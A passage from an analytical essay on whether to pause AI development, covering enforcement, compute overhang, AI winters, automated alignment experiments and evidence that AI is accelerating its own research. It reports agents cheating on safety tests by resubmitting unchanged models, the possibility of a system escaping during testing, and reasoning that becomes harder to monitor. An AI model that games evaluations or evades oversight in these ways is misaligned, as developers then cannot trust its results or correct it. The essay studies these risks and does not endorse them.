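Better methods are the hardest to control. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, training a model as good as GPT-4 would fall within the draft's limit in about three years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban the research itself, but inspectors can't count ideas, so they would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and monitoring leading researchers.

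### The power to enforce a slowdown

Anyone able to stop AI development everywhere would have to know where the chips are, enter the buildings that house them and punish governments that refuse to comply. They could also exempt themselves. A government that halted private companies while its own military continued would end up with the strongest AI and no competitors. Cowen's complaint that people worried about AI are too ready to strengthen the state is most convincing here, because the power of AI, which makes enforcement seem necessary, would also give enforcers a strong reason to abuse their authority.

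The Nvidia scandal of November 2026 shows why people might distrust the officials involved. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. According to Lau and colleagues, Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the board to take him back, and it did. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick influenced his decisions, though nobody has shown that they did. The FRONTIER Act would give the same office the power to suspend any leading AI company's work, and a president could threaten to use it against a company that had merely annoyed him.

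Congress could limit the danger by requiring a court to confirm each order quickly and making every order expire unless renewed. Buterin's plan to require three separate signatures has a similar purpose. Racing may concentrate power too, since a company or country that won decisively might be accountable to nobody. Inspecting data centres is also far less intrusive than the universal surveillance that Bostrom imagined.

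Enforcement would become more intrusive the longer a slowdown lasted. If methods kept improving at the rate Epoch estimated, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 12,500 in two years and about three in ten years. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because researchers need large experiments to find better methods. Even so, while a pause of a year or two might require inspections only at the largest data centres, a ban lasting decades could eventually require monitoring ordinary offices and homes.

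## Whether extra time would make AI safer

Even a slowdown that everybody obeyed would be worthwhile only if the risk fell during the delay. If a safe superintelligence would have saved everyone who dies during a one-year delay, that delay must lower the chance of human extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many living people as it loses. People who also count future generations can accept a smaller reduction, but they still gain nothing from a delay that leaves the risk unchanged.

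Extra time could reduce some of the danger even without progress in alignment. Hospitals could replace old software, sellers of synthetic DNA could screen their orders, and AI companies could make their models harder to steal. None of these steps requires a more capable model, and some take years, so extra time helps whenever it comes. The benefit to alignment research is harder to judge, because nobody knows how much people can learn about a dangerous system before it exists.

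### Before and after the dangerous system exists

Bostrom advises developing AGI quickly, then being prepared to slow down during scale-up and deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). This advice depends on a "safety windfall", the rapid progress in safety he expects once researchers can raise a real AGI's abilities gradually and watch for the first failures.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50%. If research on weaker systems removes a tenth of the risk each year, a one-year pause before AGI lowers it to 45%. If research on the finished system halves the risk in three months, a three-month pause after the system is built lowers it to 25%. The later pause removes five times as much risk in a quarter of the time. This difference is large enough that Bostrom would sometimes speed up AGI development. In one of his scenarios, AGI would ordinarily be five years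 away, but for some starting risks the best plan is to launch it after only 1.3 years.

Nobody has measured either rate, and the advice assumes that developers will know when to pause. A company may not recognise its first dangerous system until it has tested it, and a system able to escape might do so during the tests. Companies also use new models internally long before releasing them. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's unreleased models are already helping to build their successors, so a pause before release would come after some of the riskiest use had begun.

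### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Four of them come from the campaign. It could draw rival governments' attention to how valuable AI is, provoke AI companies into sidelining safety researchers, or turn some activists violent. If governments ignored the warnings and no catastrophe followed, people would also be less likely to believe the next warning. These risks are real, but they apply to almost any public warning about AI, including those Bostrom has published.

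Five more risks of a pause come from bad timing or bad rules. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and lead people to refuse a later one that would have helped. Regulators may demand paperwork that displaces real safety work. Development may move to less scrupulous companies and countries, or, if the rules exempt national security, into secret military projects. Countries that sign an agreement may cheat, or accuse one another of cheating. All five are reasons to design a pause carefully, and some also count against pausing soon.

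The other five could happen even if a pause held. People would live for longer with the dangers of existing AI and without the help of better systems. A recession might make them poorer and more hostile to one another, and the officials enforcing the pause might become tyrants. Computing power could build up and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities later, or the pause might never end.

The last danger is that leaders keep postponing the launch, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who has decided to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, leaders may feel that it is too soon. They are also unlikely to be very old or very ill, so they have less personal reason to hurry. Past restrictions have varied widely in how long they lasted. Biologists ended their 1974 pause on recombinant DNA after about seven months, while America's ban on supersonic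 flight over land was still in force after most of the people who imposed it had died.

The acceptable chance of a pause becoming permanent depends on how much the pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a successful launch is worth 1, a catastrophe 0 and a permanent ban 0.03 (roughly 40 years of life divided by Bostrom's 1,400). A pause that would cut the risk from 20% to 10% is then worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11%. If it would cut the risk from 50% to 25%, that chance can be as high as 35%. Someone who thinks the present world is half as good as a successful launch could accept a 25% chance of permanence in the first case.

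The danger also depends on who pauses. Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer using up its own lead, because such a pause needs no enforcers and ends when a competitor catches up. But leads are now only a few months long. A government moratorium could last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy and military secrecy. A worldwide prohibition with good inspections would close the military loophole, but it might last forever because no country would be outside it to continue development. Bostrom sees some promise in a smaller deal between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

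### Overhang

An overhang builds up if companies stop training larger models but keep buying chips and improving their methods. Suppose a pause lasts two years, the supply of chips triples each year, and the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, as Epoch estimated. The first model after the pause could then have

3² × 2³ = 72

times the effective computing power of the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would have covered the same distance in several steps, and people could have learned something from each.

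This is a reasonable fear, but even after the jump, AI would be no more advanced than if developers had never paused. Society would gain two years to prepare for the stronger model but lose the experience of living with the models in between. Which matters more depends on whether people can learn about stronger models from the ways weaker ones fail. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with the founders of Mechanize on this same issue.

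Governments could also make the jump smaller by limiting chip purchases during the pause, or by allowing each training run after it to be only somewhat larger than the last. Methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause too. The worst design would be a pause that covers only training and ends for everyone on a fixed date, because every company would spend it preparing to race.

### Research that needs new models, and researchers who leave

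Supporters of acceleration often say that safety researchers learn most from the newest models. Amodei gives the same reason for thinking that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. Before capable models existed, alignment researchers worked largely from theory, and critics think much of that theory has aged badly. A long pause could bring back those conditions, in which plausible ideas become accepted because nobody can test them.

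But researchers could still study existing models during a pause on stronger ones, and they have much left to learn from them. For example, they still can't reliably stop today's models from cheating. The objection is stronger for longer pauses, because researchers would gradually run out of things to learn from existing models, and for failures that appear only in more capable systems.

Researchers may also leave a company that pauses for one that doesn't. Limits that cover a whole country would stop them from doing this domestically, and researchers who move abroad can't take data centres with them. Their need for data centres protects a pause only while a few countries control the supply of advanced chips. A paused company can also keep its staff busy with safety work, and OpenAI used some of its resources this way in August.

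### Whether a pause would become an AI winter

AI has had long slumps, which researchers call winters. Britain cut most of its AI funding after the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field in 1973, and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in the late 1980s. The LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (30 November 2026) argues that a pause would probably become another winter.

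Investors are paying for data centres because they expect much better models. If governments temporarily forbade those models, investors might cancel the next data centres, chip makers would cut back, and engineers would find other jobs. The investment, chip production and engineers wouldn't all return as soon as the pause ended, so a planned delay of one year might last five or ten.

However, earlier funders lost interest because AI had disappointed them, whereas today's models have paying customers who would keep using them during a pause. Research also continued through the last winter. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a type of neural network that Google later used for speech recognition and translation. A pause could cause a little of both a winter and an overhang, but it could not cause the worst of both, because a large overhang requires companies to keep buying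 chips, which they would stop doing in a winter.

Calls to slow AI development have not driven investors away so far. In November, two months after Amodei called for a slower pace, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest public share offering ever. But such calls cost investors nothing, and the pauses of 2026 were too short to test whether investors would stay through a long one.

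An AI winter would especially weaken the case for delay because AI companies employ many of the leading safety researchers and pay for the computing power they use. If that money disappeared, safety research would slow down too, and few people would be left to make use of the extra time. Anyone who proposes a long pause should therefore say who would fund the safety work during it.

### How fast safety research is moving

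Anthropic has produced some of the most encouraging evidence about the speed of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, seeking power, making things up and agreeing with users who are wrong. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours.

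Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests. Chen and colleagues hid the test questions from the agents, as well as the existence of one further test. They also rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

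The top-scoring method for each of the ten problems also improved the model's behaviour on the hidden test. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents were improving models with only a few billion parameters, which partly answers the objection that safety research needs the newest models. Doing the research did require a strong model, Opus 4.8, but a pause on training new models could leave it running.

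For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

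The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so its score partly reflects luck. The result shows that AI can search quickly for a fix once somebody has written a good test, but not that it is better than experienced researchers at judging which problems matter.

In a more realistic experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an audit covering the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. If weaker models can align stronger ones this quickly, a pause of a few months could achieve a lot. But the early version had already received some alignment training,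 and nobody checked whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

These experiments covered only failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Agents have no clear target to optimize when a failure is new or very rare, and failures that appear only after days of independent work are slow and expensive to test for. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model that might score higher by chance. They warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might try harder.

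AI systems that do alignment research could mislead people even if they are honest, too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment includes many tasks that have no clear right answer and are hard for people to check. AI agents doing these tasks may make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. A company would then believe it had aligned its next system when it hadn't. If the paper is right, extra time could make developers more confident without making AI any safer. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's four writers, wants a pause now.

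If new models are harder to monitor than old ones, a pause would preserve a safeguard even without a research breakthrough, because people would keep using the old models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, and written reasoning was one of the main things investigators used to understand the attack on Hugging Face.

The pauses of 2026 are poor evidence of what a longer pause would achieve. The fixes OpenAI has described, such as isolating its tests more tightly, make the next experiment safer, and a company can complete many of them in weeks. But they only contain a misaligned model and don't make it better aligned.

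### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A late pause is useful only if people have enough time to act between the arrival of a recognisably dangerous system and that of an uncontrollable one. Recursive self-improvement could make that time very short. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up is important evidence that recursive self-improvement has begun.

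The main public measurement of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its models' scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reports. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent growth look faster.

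METR's 80% figure applies only to the acceleration as of October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but that METR doesn't think these can explain why it has lasted.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the redacted evidence, thinks these findings imply something much more dramatic inside the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that models improve partly through more computing power and partly through better methods. Suppose each contributes half. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve three times as fast, because

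0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

Better methods in turn need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a standard economic model where the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, tripling the rate of discovery requires 3² = 9 times as much work. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause, which gives a range of four to nine times. She then raises her guess to about ten times as much work per day, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

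Anthropic employees gave a similar figure, about 12, in informal polls. But Infobae reports that METR considered those answers very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought. Cotra's number depends heavily on the assumption that researchers' work and experiments matter equally. If researchers' work counted for only a third, the same reasoning would require a 27-fold increase, which is hard to believe and would suggest that AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

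An estimate based on code is lower. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. In Cotra's simplified model, doubling output would raise the overall pace by only about 20%, so Kwa's lower limit of a doubling can't account for most of what METR measured. But coding is only part of research, and the models improved between spring and October.

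Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Ramez Naam cites, attribute much of the recent acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause at Anthropic. These views only partly conflict, because training compute is only one input and Anthropic is only one company. METR's figure drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, which suggests that the rest of the industry has accelerated less. Earlier in the year, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that one impressive Anthropic model might have been a one-off product of unusually heavy spending. METR's data on three later, unreleased models make that explanation less likely.

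People also disagree about whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks. METR found no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress. But Infobae notes that METR has little confidence in this conclusion, and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Naam's figures on real work are another reason for doubt, since agents that fail most long tasks still need people to check and redirect them.

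Outsiders can't settle the dispute while Anthropic withholds the evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That worry is sensible, but withholding the evidence leaves governments to decide when to slow AI down without the facts that matter most. They could ask for a confidential briefing, which wouldn't reveal anything to competitors.

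### Pausing early or late

Suppose four more generations of models separate today's systems from an uncontrollable one. If each takes six months, people have two years. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all four arrive in about 11 months, and the last takes about three weeks. A four-month assessment like the one Apollo Research plans at OpenAI would take longer than the last two generations combined. Evidence that AI is causing the acceleration, and that it is compounding, is therefore a reason to slow down early, while people still have time to notice what is happening and agree on a response.

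The same evidence could instead favour a late pause, if AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else. If AI made safety research ten times faster, one month of a late pause would produce as much safety work as ten months without AI's help. The experiments by Chen and colleagues support this possibility for problems with good tests. Bowkis and colleagues give reason to doubt it for problems where people can't judge the answers, which may include the most dangerous ones. So the better safety work is found to be keeping up, the stronger the case for pausing late rather than early.

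If Garicano and Imas are right that spending and other inputs explain most of the acceleration, there is less need to hurry into a pause. Companies can't keep accelerating their spending for long, and governments can watch data centres being built. An early pause would then use up political support and investors' patience when researchers had less to learn, so it would be safer to save the pause for later.

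Anyone who plans to pause late still has to recognise when to do it. In August, Anthropic said its models hadn't reached its warning threshold of two years' progress in one. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models carried little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If a company and its evaluators can disagree for months about whether it has crossed its own threshold, the signal for a late pause has to come well before stopping becomes urgent.
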